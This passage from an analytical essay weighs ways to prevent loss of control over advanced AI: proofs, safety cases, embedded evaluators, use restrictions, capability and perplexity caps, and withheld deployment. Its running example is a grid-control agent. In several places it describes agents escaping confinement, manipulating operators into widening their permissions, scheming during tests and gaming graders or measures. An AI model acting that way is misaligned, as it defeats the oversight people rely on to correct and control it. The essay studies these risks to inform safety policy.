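for every model m that the engineers consider possible, where ε is the tolerable probability over a stated period.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods, the mathematical techniques for checking software, can cope with general-purpose neural networks. They point out that engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for more modest programs. This is a good reason not to expect a proof about everything a large model might do. But Dalrymple and colleagues apply the guarantee to the whole system, meaning the AI together with the hardware and software around it. The grid company could put a checker between the agent and the switches that lets through only commands with a valid certificate. Nobody would then have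 to prove anything about the agent's weights. The theorem about the halting problem would not rule this out either, because the checker can reject safe commands that it can't certify.

A checker that can reject the agent's commands makes the agent less useful. It might also make the grid less safe. If a power station fails and the agent has seconds to cut demand, the checker could cause a blackout by rejecting an unusual but correct command.

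### The gap between the model and the world

The main objection to this approach is that a proof applies to a model of the world, which may differ from the real world. The *If Anyone Builds It* website gives an example from computer memory. Engineers could correctly prove from a circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, but the diagram leaves out some of the physics. In real chips, rapid activity in neighbouring cells can disturb that cell electrically, an effect known as rowhammer.

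Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let δ be the probability that the world matches none of the engineers' models, or that the specification omits a harm people care about. The chance of harm over the period is then at most

ε + δ.

If the verifier reduces ε to one in a billion but δ is one in a hundred, the limit is still about 1 per cent, and a stronger proof would barely lower it. The verifier cannot calculate δ, because it relies on the models whose accuracy is in doubt.

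Dalrymple and colleagues propose pessimistic world models and multiple specifications to reduce this problem. How well these work probably depends on the kind of harm. Engineers have measured the flow of electricity for more than a century, so δ may be small for a fault that overloads a line. But the agent could also escape control by persuading an operator to widen its permissions, or by finding a flaw in the company's software. To rule that out, the world model would need to describe the operators' judgement and every program in the building. Proof therefore seems most promising for harms that engineers already understand well. Proving that the agent cannot overload a line would still be worthwhile, because it would remove one way for the grid to fail.

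### What AI-written proofs change

Formal verification used to be expensive largely because specialists had to write the proofs by hand. By late 2026 AI systems could write very difficult proofs, which removes much of the cost. The grid company wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote a proof, since a small conventional program can check each step. The Playbook says that every change to a system or its setting means its safety has to be assessed again. Cheaper proofs would help with this problem too. If the company gave the agent a new data feed, it could have the guarantee proved again overnight.

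Making proofs easier to produce reduces ε, though, and doesn't change δ. Somebody still has to decide what counts as harm and describe how the grid and its operators behave. AI can draft the specification and the world model too, but no simple program can check whether a specification captures what people care about. If one AI system wrote both of these and the proof, a mistake in the specification or the world model could go unnoticed in the proof. A misaligned system might even leave a gap on purpose. Much of the work would shift from writing proofs to reviewing their assumptions, which people do slowly and not always well.

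The approach is still at the research stage. Dalrymple is affiliated with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA supports this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme. Its *Funded projects* page lists teams working on formal verification, category theory (a branch of mathematics useful for combining models) and "sociotechnical integration", and marks the programme's funding as open.

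### Safety cases

A company that can't prove its system is safe may still be able to make a good argument that it is, in the form of a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. They spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt the older approach, in which companies followed design rules and the authorities assumed that this ensured safety. In some industries, regulators must now approve a safety case before granting a licence.

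Current work on safety cases for the most advanced AI goes back largely to Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and to a slightly earlier paper by Joshua Clymer and others. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts:

- Objectives define what "safe enough" means, for instance as a limit on the yearly chance of a given level of harm.
- Arguments explain why the system meets the objectives.
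- Evidence, such as test results, supports the arguments.
- Scope sets out the conditions under which all this holds.

The objective must concern outcomes, so showing that the developer used the best available tests isn't enough. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

For the grid agent in its second year, the objective might be to keep the yearly chance that it causes a region-wide blackout lasting more than a day below one in 100,000. The scope would be limited to one version of the model in one control room, with authority to shift at most 5 per cent of supply in an hour. It would expire after a year, or sooner if any of this changed. A very short version of the argument could rest on three claims.

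| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate device blocks any larger shift in supply | Inspection of the design; trials on a copy of the control system | Many small shifts add up to a large one |
| Operators can take over and restore power within an hour | Unannounced drills | Operators lose their skills as they come to rely on the agent |
| The agent will not gain further access or authority | Tests of its abilities; its record with read-only access | It is more capable than the tests suggest, or behaves differently once it has authority |

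The company can support the first two claims with ordinary engineering. The third is much harder to support, and the other two partly depend on it, because an agent that gained enough access might disable the device or lock the operators out.

Buhl and colleagues describe several ways to argue for a claim like the third. A company can argue that the agent is not capable enough to do serious harm even if it tried (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that it reliably would not do harm (trustworthiness). It can also rely on another AI system's assessment of the agent (deference). In 2024 developers had reasonably established methods only for inability arguments. Those arguments stop working as models improve, and they are by definition hard to make for a highly advanced agent. Evidence for the other arguments is scarcer because a capable system may change its behaviour to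 pass a test. Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will need to understand how a model works inside, which they could not yet do.

So a defender of safety cases and a defender of the Playbook could agree about most of the grid agent's case and disagree about one claim. This seems to be an advantage of safety cases over simply asserting that the agent is safe, because critics can see the weakest claim and challenge it.

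The expiry date also partly meets the objection that assurance goes out of date. In a sample case, Buhl and colleagues allow a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and in the software around it. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case. Developers should also watch for signs that the existing case has failed, for instance by comparing a safeguard's real success rate with the rate they assumed.

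A grid agent is a fairly favourable example because it has only one job. Companies have mostly released their leading models for open-ended use by anyone, and nobody can check every situation that might arise. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of general release. They add that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until an adequate case is possible.

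### Objections to AI safety cases

Safety engineers have criticised these AI safety cases for starting too late. Feakins and colleagues argue that the literature mostly takes a finished model and explains why it is safe to release, often on the grounds that the developer looked for problems and found none. In aviation, test flights are only one step in the argument. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers worked throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. A proper safety case begins before development and continues until the operator retires the system. Otherwise, they warn, it may become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

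They add that the main reason for using safety cases in AI is that such cases have worked in dangerous industries. If AI developers borrow the name but leave out the methods, that record no longer supports what they are doing.

The criticism is somewhat hard on Buhl and colleagues, who describe a safety case as a living document that developers start during design and keep updating after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the discussion brief. Their criticism seems right on the substance. If the grid agent's developer rewarded it in training for few reported outages, the agent may have learned to discourage reports. The training records would show that risk, but a test of the finished agent might easily miss it.

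Feakins and colleagues want developers to list the hazards and record what they did about each one during development, at deployment and afterwards. Someone with the authority to do so then accepts whatever risk is left. As an example, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. In tests, a training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, though these are not rates to expect in ordinary use. A developer who accepts the remaining risk would still have to explain why it is tolerable.

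According to Buhl and colleagues, critics also say that safety cases in any industry give false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write or review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that AI companies will produce high-assurance safety cases in time if very capable systems arrive within a few years. He also thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", a phrase Feakins and colleagues quote. A team whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a reason to overlook signs that it isn't. Greenblatt would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

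OpenAI's position in autumn 2026 gives some support to his doubt about timing. On 28 September the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding wanted behaviour. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" that it was still building towards. It said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

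*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the specific requirements in OpenAI's guidelines. The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, isolates it and monitors it. A colleague from outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

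These rules apply during training, so they partly address the complaint that AI safety cases begin only at release. The dissenting report is also a sensible remedy for the bias that worries Greenblatt. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which has a large stake in the outcome.

### Who judges the case

Buhl and colleagues recommend that an independent third party review each safety case before the decision-makers see it. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too little because a model could do serious damage inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by testing the model. Apollo Research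 cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

Anthropic went furthest in opening itself to outsiders. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, has "employee-like access" inside the company. Some of the relevant evidence is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors if published, so Anthropic wants evaluators to see it and publish their own conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto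 their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

That exception turned out to be large. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and explain which of them mattered. Outsiders therefore know METR's opinion but cannot check most of the reasoning behind it. This matters more because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

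It was still an improvement on METR's earlier exercise across several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which METR could disclose the companies' non-public information only with their approval.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen four organisations, each with its own task:

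- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's internal tests of alignment, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).
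- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's control.

For the last assignment, Apollo Research is looking for evidence about particular models. This is a much smaller task than showing that they will never fail, so it is compatible with the view in Apollo's Playbook that nobody can assure safety in advance. According to the plan, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Together, these claims are close to the outline of a safety case. The fourth supports the third, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if any attempts would have gone unnoticed.

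The restrictions on this work are considerable. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors may publish what an employee tells them in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In return, Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises, and can disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

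Other researchers told NPR that this falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not already approved. Von Arx thinks free conversation matters because employees know what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it does not fulfil the promise.

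Nobody forced OpenAI to do this, so it could presumably also stop. The comparison with nuclear power is weakest here, because a nuclear regulator can refuse a licence when a safety case fails. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, has no legal power even to make companies share them. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee listed what British policy lacks in *Guardrails for growth*, including independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop dangerous systems. The first item on the list is a definition of the harms and of the risks that are acceptable. Until a public body defines acceptable risk, a company that writes a safety case also chooses the level of risk it has to meet.

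## The first response: staying out of the vulnerable state

Safety cases and formal proofs can lower the chance of a serious fault, but neither can rule one out. People who favour prevention conclude that society should make sure no fault can be fatal. A power-grid agent that only drafts advice might be misaligned or malfunction every week, but an operator still decides whether to act on the advice. The company therefore has much less to prove about the agent.

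The vulnerable state requires AI systems to have capability, access and authority together, so a society can avoid it by withholding any one of the three. Some proposals would restrict what capable systems may do and access. Others would stop companies from building systems above a certain level of capability.

### Restricting use

Stix and colleagues focus on restricting use, because researchers don't agree on which capabilities would let a system cause loss of control, or at what level those capabilities become dangerous. A utility can decide what to connect to its control network without waiting for researchers to agree.

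Stix and colleagues start with the deployment context. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps to select targets work in the same environment, but only the targeting system is in a high-stakes context. In such a context, a malfunction is likely to cause severe harm, and the surroundings are so complex and leave so little time to react that one failure can quickly set off others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They include AI research because AI systems that speed it up might cause runaway growth in capability.

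Whatever the context, they want deployers to trace how a failure could spread to other systems, including ordinary software. For example, a bad forecast from the grid agent might lead an automatic trading program to buy too little power for the next morning.

For each affordance, the deployer should ask whether the task needs it and what else the agent could do with it. An agent that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords could give itself more computing power or wider access. For permissions, Stix and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, an established computer security rule that gives a user or program only the authority its task requires. The deployer should also consider how much oversight people would lose. An agent that may run any code can act without its overseer knowing. Deployers should treat requests for wider access with suspicion, because an advanced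 system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them.

For the grid company, following this advice might look like this:

| Decision | What the company does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Uses the agent for forecasts and advice, never for switching | Corrections within seconds; savings on night staff |
| Affordances | Supplies data through a one-way feed, with no connection to the internet or the control network | The agent can't look up a report of a fallen power line |
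| Permissions | Lets the agent write to one advice screen, but not run its own code or message staff | Engineers must program each new kind of analysis themselves |
| Review | Reassesses all this at set times and whenever the model or its job changes | Better models arrive later |

The ban on switching is probably the most burdensome restriction. If the agent recommends 300 adjustments a day and an operator spends a minute on each, the work takes five hours a day. A busy operator may start approving the recommendations without reading them, and the agent will then have most of the authority that the company meant to withhold.

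The company could also give the agent partial permissions, such as allowing it to raise the output of power stations but not to cut off customers. That would recover some of the lost speed while ruling out one way to cause a blackout.

Stix and colleagues make an exception to this weighing of benefits and risks. They would refuse a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. An absolute rule makes sense here because it doesn't depend on an estimate of a very small probability, which could easily be wrong. But a ban on direct control would still allow an AI system to interpret radar signals for a commander, and a false report of incoming missiles could lead the commander to launch. Governments would also have to decide which other uses to ban, since nuclear weapons are the Playbook's only example.

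### How the restrictions could fail

Stix and colleagues expect such restrictions to reduce the risk now and in the near future, but not indefinitely. They describe two ways society could still become vulnerable.

On the human-led route, people give capable systems too much access and authority. They may do this because they misjudge a system, knowingly accept more risk to get more use out of it, or fear falling behind competitors. The grid company takes this route if it lets its agent switch power stations in the second year because the forecasts were good in the first.

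On the AI-led route, a system gets the access by itself, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the software that confines it. Apollo Research notes in its summary that the two routes may combine. For example, the agent might correctly report that it could have prevented last week's blackout if it had been connected to the control network, and a manager might then connect it. The manager could not tell from the report whether it was honest advice or the first step of a plan.

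The AI-led route is the more serious problem for this response, because a rule about what companies may permit binds only the companies. If an agent is capable enough to get round its restrictions, read-only access is another safeguard that might fail, and the company is relying on containment. Restricting use can therefore keep society out of the vulnerable state only while AI systems aren't capable enough to undo the restrictions, which is a reason to limit capability as well.

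### Proposals to limit capability

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind today's AI systems.

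How long such a ban would last depends on what counts as safe. If "safe" means the system will never cause loss of control, and Stix and colleagues are right that nobody can show this, the ban would be permanent. If scientists only had to agree that the risk was tolerably low, the ban could end.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, has drafted an international agreement to implement a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Its members would track advanced AI chips, so that they could check on each other without relying on trust, and would ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* that a superintelligence whose drives are only loosely related to its operators' intentions goes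 wrong "by default". If so, restricting its uses would not help much, and the only safe course is not to build it.

Inspectors can check a cap on computing power by counting chips. But researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer who stayed under the cap could train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. The draft agreement restricts research partly for this reason, but new ideas would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a warehouse full of chips.

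Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. It proposes that AI companies agree on a limit to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people, and relax that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

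One of OpenAI's reasons is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This concern goes further than the Playbook, which attributes loss of control to malfunctions. It is closer to Yampolskiy's view that even a faultless superintelligence could leave people powerless.

The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

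That seems a little unfair, because a limit that rises only when a developer has shown enough evidence is still a limit, as long as someone can reject the evidence. But OpenAI's proposal does depend on assurance in advance. A developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient, which requires something very like a safety case. If no such case can be convincing, the limit should never rise. If reviewers accept weak cases, society becomes vulnerable in stages. Unlike MIRI's draft, the proposal is therefore mainly a way to delay vulnerability until safety methods are good enough. Delay has some value, and Apollo Research's own advice is to "avoid or delay" the vulnerable state.

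### Measuring capability by perplexity

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it, and AI companies have used different measures. Stix and colleagues compare two thresholds from 2025 for AI that can do AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, whereas Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress. A model might reach one threshold without reaching the other.

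OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the methods of building modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict data. If so, how well a model predicts, which perplexity measures, should be a good indicator of what the finished system can do.

Developers measure it on text that the model has not seen. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Let p₁ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on for N tokens. The average loss is

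L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and the perplexity is eᴸ. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. No model can reach that on ordinary text, which is partly unpredictable.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal source code. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, the perplexity was about 2.7. Pachocki published such figures for successive models, although they help competitors gauge OpenAI's progress.

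Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has continued to track progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity also reflects gains in efficiency, which a cap on computing power misses. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers it a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, though perhaps not exactly the right basis.

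Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable.

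Lorica gives an example of what the measure misses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Caputo raised a similar objection to laws based on the scale of pretraining in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), when companies were starting to get large gains from models that reason at length before answering.

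Ivanov estimates the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Among models with the same perplexity before further training, scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies under a cap, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov warns that progress could be faster than he estimates, because companies would put more effort into the other methods if pretraining were capped.

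A company could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to every Z in the test text. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite and it passes as extremely weak. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could use subtler ones. It could also change its training method for good reasons and make the scores hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues therefore want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and to give models extra training that might bring out hidden abilities.

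Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies under the cap would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the rules, or everyone agreed to relax them, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the cap. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the cap, preferably with a limit on research into better methods as well. They argue that a delay is worse than no delay only if the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time, and that companies could improve an imperfect standard once they had one.

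This seems right, but it supports a fairly modest claim. A perplexity limit would buy time, but it would not by itself keep society out of the vulnerable state. Larsen and colleagues think that developers may already be able to turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher by post-training alone, and such a system could then help to build smarter ones despite the limit. Limits on capability also can't replace limits on use, because a model's score doesn't show what people have connected it to, and even a rather weak model would be dangerous in charge of nuclear weapons.

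### Is the pressure a matter of policy?

Stix and colleagues write that economic and strategic pressure makes it implausible that society will stay out of the vulnerable state. This is a forecast of what companies and governments will choose, and it could become self-fulfilling if policymakers took it as a reason not to try. Stix and colleagues also write that the outcome is not "set in stone" and consider avoiding vulnerability and reducing faults the most robust approach today.

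Defenders of prevention reply that governments can counter the pressure. Many countries forbid clinics to edit the genes of embryos for pregnancy, however much customers would pay. In AI, much of the pressure comes from competition, and a common rule would reduce it. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argues that shared rules would stop cautious companies from falling behind. Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards the same month. Outlook Business reports that Pachocki also said AI companies could not deal with the risks alone and called for more cooperation with governments.

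The reply is convincing about competition, but some of the pressure would exist even without competitors. The grid company would save money by letting its agent switch power stations even if no other utility had an agent. A common rule wouldn't remove that temptation, which would grow as agents improved and the years passed without an accident. A single agreement therefore wouldn't be enough. A government would have to keep enforcing the rule against companies that could point to real benefits and a good safety record, as governments already manage to do in some industries.

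Policy also has less influence over the AI-led route. A government can fine a company for giving an agent too much authority, but a fine won't deter the agent from taking that authority itself. To close that route, governments would have to limit capability or require companies to secure their systems well enough that an agent couldn't widen its own access.

### Has society already become vulnerable?

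Prevention in the strict sense is possible only if society isn't vulnerable yet. In November 2025, Stix and colleagues took the expert consensus to be that AI systems were not capable enough to enable loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached much the same judgement in February.

Some later judgements are more pessimistic. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In early December Larsen and colleagues wrote that AI progress should slow down immediately because alignment, control, security and society's readiness are all inadequate.

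These statements contradict the February judgement less than they seem to. Christiano was forecasting a takeover by an AI system within three years, which would require society to be vulnerable at some point before then, but not necessarily today. Larsen and colleagues are judging how well prepared people are, and people can be poorly prepared for a danger that has not yet arrived. The February judgement may still be out of date, because agents have improved so much.

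Access and authority are easier to observe than capability, and they provide stronger evidence that society is becoming vulnerable. AI research is one of the Playbook's high-stakes contexts, and AI agents already do a lot of it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several teams at OpenAI had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. OpenAI stressed that people still set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. The case of the agent that escaped from its training environment also shows that a system can get access nobody meant to give it, though not that it could have done grave harm with that access.

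Whether society is vulnerable probably depends on the degree of loss of control. An agent might need only skill at finding software flaws and a central place in a country's infrastructure to cause a bounded loss, such as a long power shortage. By late 2026 that combination no longer seems far-fetched, at least where companies have been careless. A strict loss would require far greater abilities, and there is much less evidence that any system has them. Society could therefore be vulnerable to a bounded loss and still have time to avoid a strict one.

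Nobody knows where the threshold lies, so monitoring what pushes society towards it may be more useful than trying to identify when society crosses it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power. Two of these concern authority and oversight, which a perplexity score does not measure.

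If society has already crossed the threshold in some places, prevention there means taking back the access and authority people have granted, which is harder than withholding them. A grid company that has let its night operators go has to hire and train people who can balance the grid by hand before it can return its agent to read-only access. Until they are ready, it depends on an agent it no longer trusts.

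## The second response: withholding deployment

Withholding deployment, the Playbook's second response, is a decision about one system at a time. A developer can keep a model from everyone, and a deployer can decline to use a model that the developer has released. A grid company, for example, can decide not to install an agent, which is easier than taking authority back from one it already relies on.

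### The case for waiting

The company that deploys the agent knows the most about it and collects most of the savings, while its customers would sit through the blackout without having had a say. It therefore seems fair to require the company to show that the agent is safe enough, rather than requiring others to show that it is dangerous. Regulators already treat medicines this way, requiring manufacturers to produce evidence from trials before they sell a drug.

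The other main argument is that waiting is easy to reverse. A company that keeps an agent off this year can turn it on next year, and loses a year of savings. A deployment may be impossible to undo, most obviously when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed such a release to do more safety tests. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports Altman's point that nobody can retract weights once they are public. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated". OpenAI released the model the following month.

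The argument is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it. But withdrawal gets harder as customers build their work around the model, and a system that has escaped human control is by definition hard to withdraw. A bill in the US Congress would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. In August 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was pushing to pass it before the end of the year, according to an article on his office's website.

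How long a company should wait depends on what it can learn in the meantime. Let q be the probability that the agent would cause a disaster costing H, and b the benefit that the company gives up by waiting a year. Let r be the chance that a year of further study would reveal the danger, if there is one. If the company deploys at the end of the year unless it has found a danger, waiting is worthwhile when

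r × q × H > b.

A one in 10,000 chance of the Playbook's three-month power shortage, for example, makes q × H about $200 million. If the agent would save $20 million a year, waiting a year makes sense if further study has more than a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault. If nobody studies the agent, r is zero, and the company gives up $20 million in savings and faces the same risk a year later.

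Each year of study that finds nothing should also lower q, so if the harm H is finite, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. If H is infinite, waiting is always worthwhile, just as ALARP would then require every precaution.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers have withheld models for years, at first to prevent misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, others had published a model of similar size. The danger turned out to be smaller than OpenAI had feared, and the nine-month delay did little lasting harm.

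Claude Mythos Preview was a much more capable model. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make the model generally available, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that would use the model for defence. About a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined Project Glasswing, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and said it hoped to release models of this class more widely once it had better safeguards. Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily, as its safety policy did not require it to.

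Restricting access in this way protects mainly against misuse, by giving defenders time to repair their software before attackers have a similar tool. It protects less against misalignment or pure malfunction, because the model still works on code that much of the world depends on. The partners are skilled and presumably watch the model closely, which helps, but if it had a hidden fault, this code would be among the worst places for the fault to appear. A company worried mainly about loss of control might instead allow many users but only trivial tasks.

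### The training pause of August 2026

OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 were closer to the Playbook's concerns. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, in which the company had promised to pause development if a model reached that level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

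OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until smaller runs and tests had produced more evidence of alignment. Other research and product work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

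OpenAI said it slowed down because its unreleased models had attacked Hugging Face in July and because it had separately become worried about Astra, which it said had no part in the attack. It also wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. If so, holding back the finished model isn't enough, and a developer may have to stop during training.

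OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after failing to rule out that it could do something catastrophic, without having shown that it could. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed, as advocates of withholding would like. However, the delay was short, and OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model met the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

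The policy allows a developer to proceed once its safeguards are strong enough, so the release did not necessarily violate it. But OpenAI was also revising the policy at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the safeguards had improved to meet the policy's requirements and how much the requirements themselves were changing.

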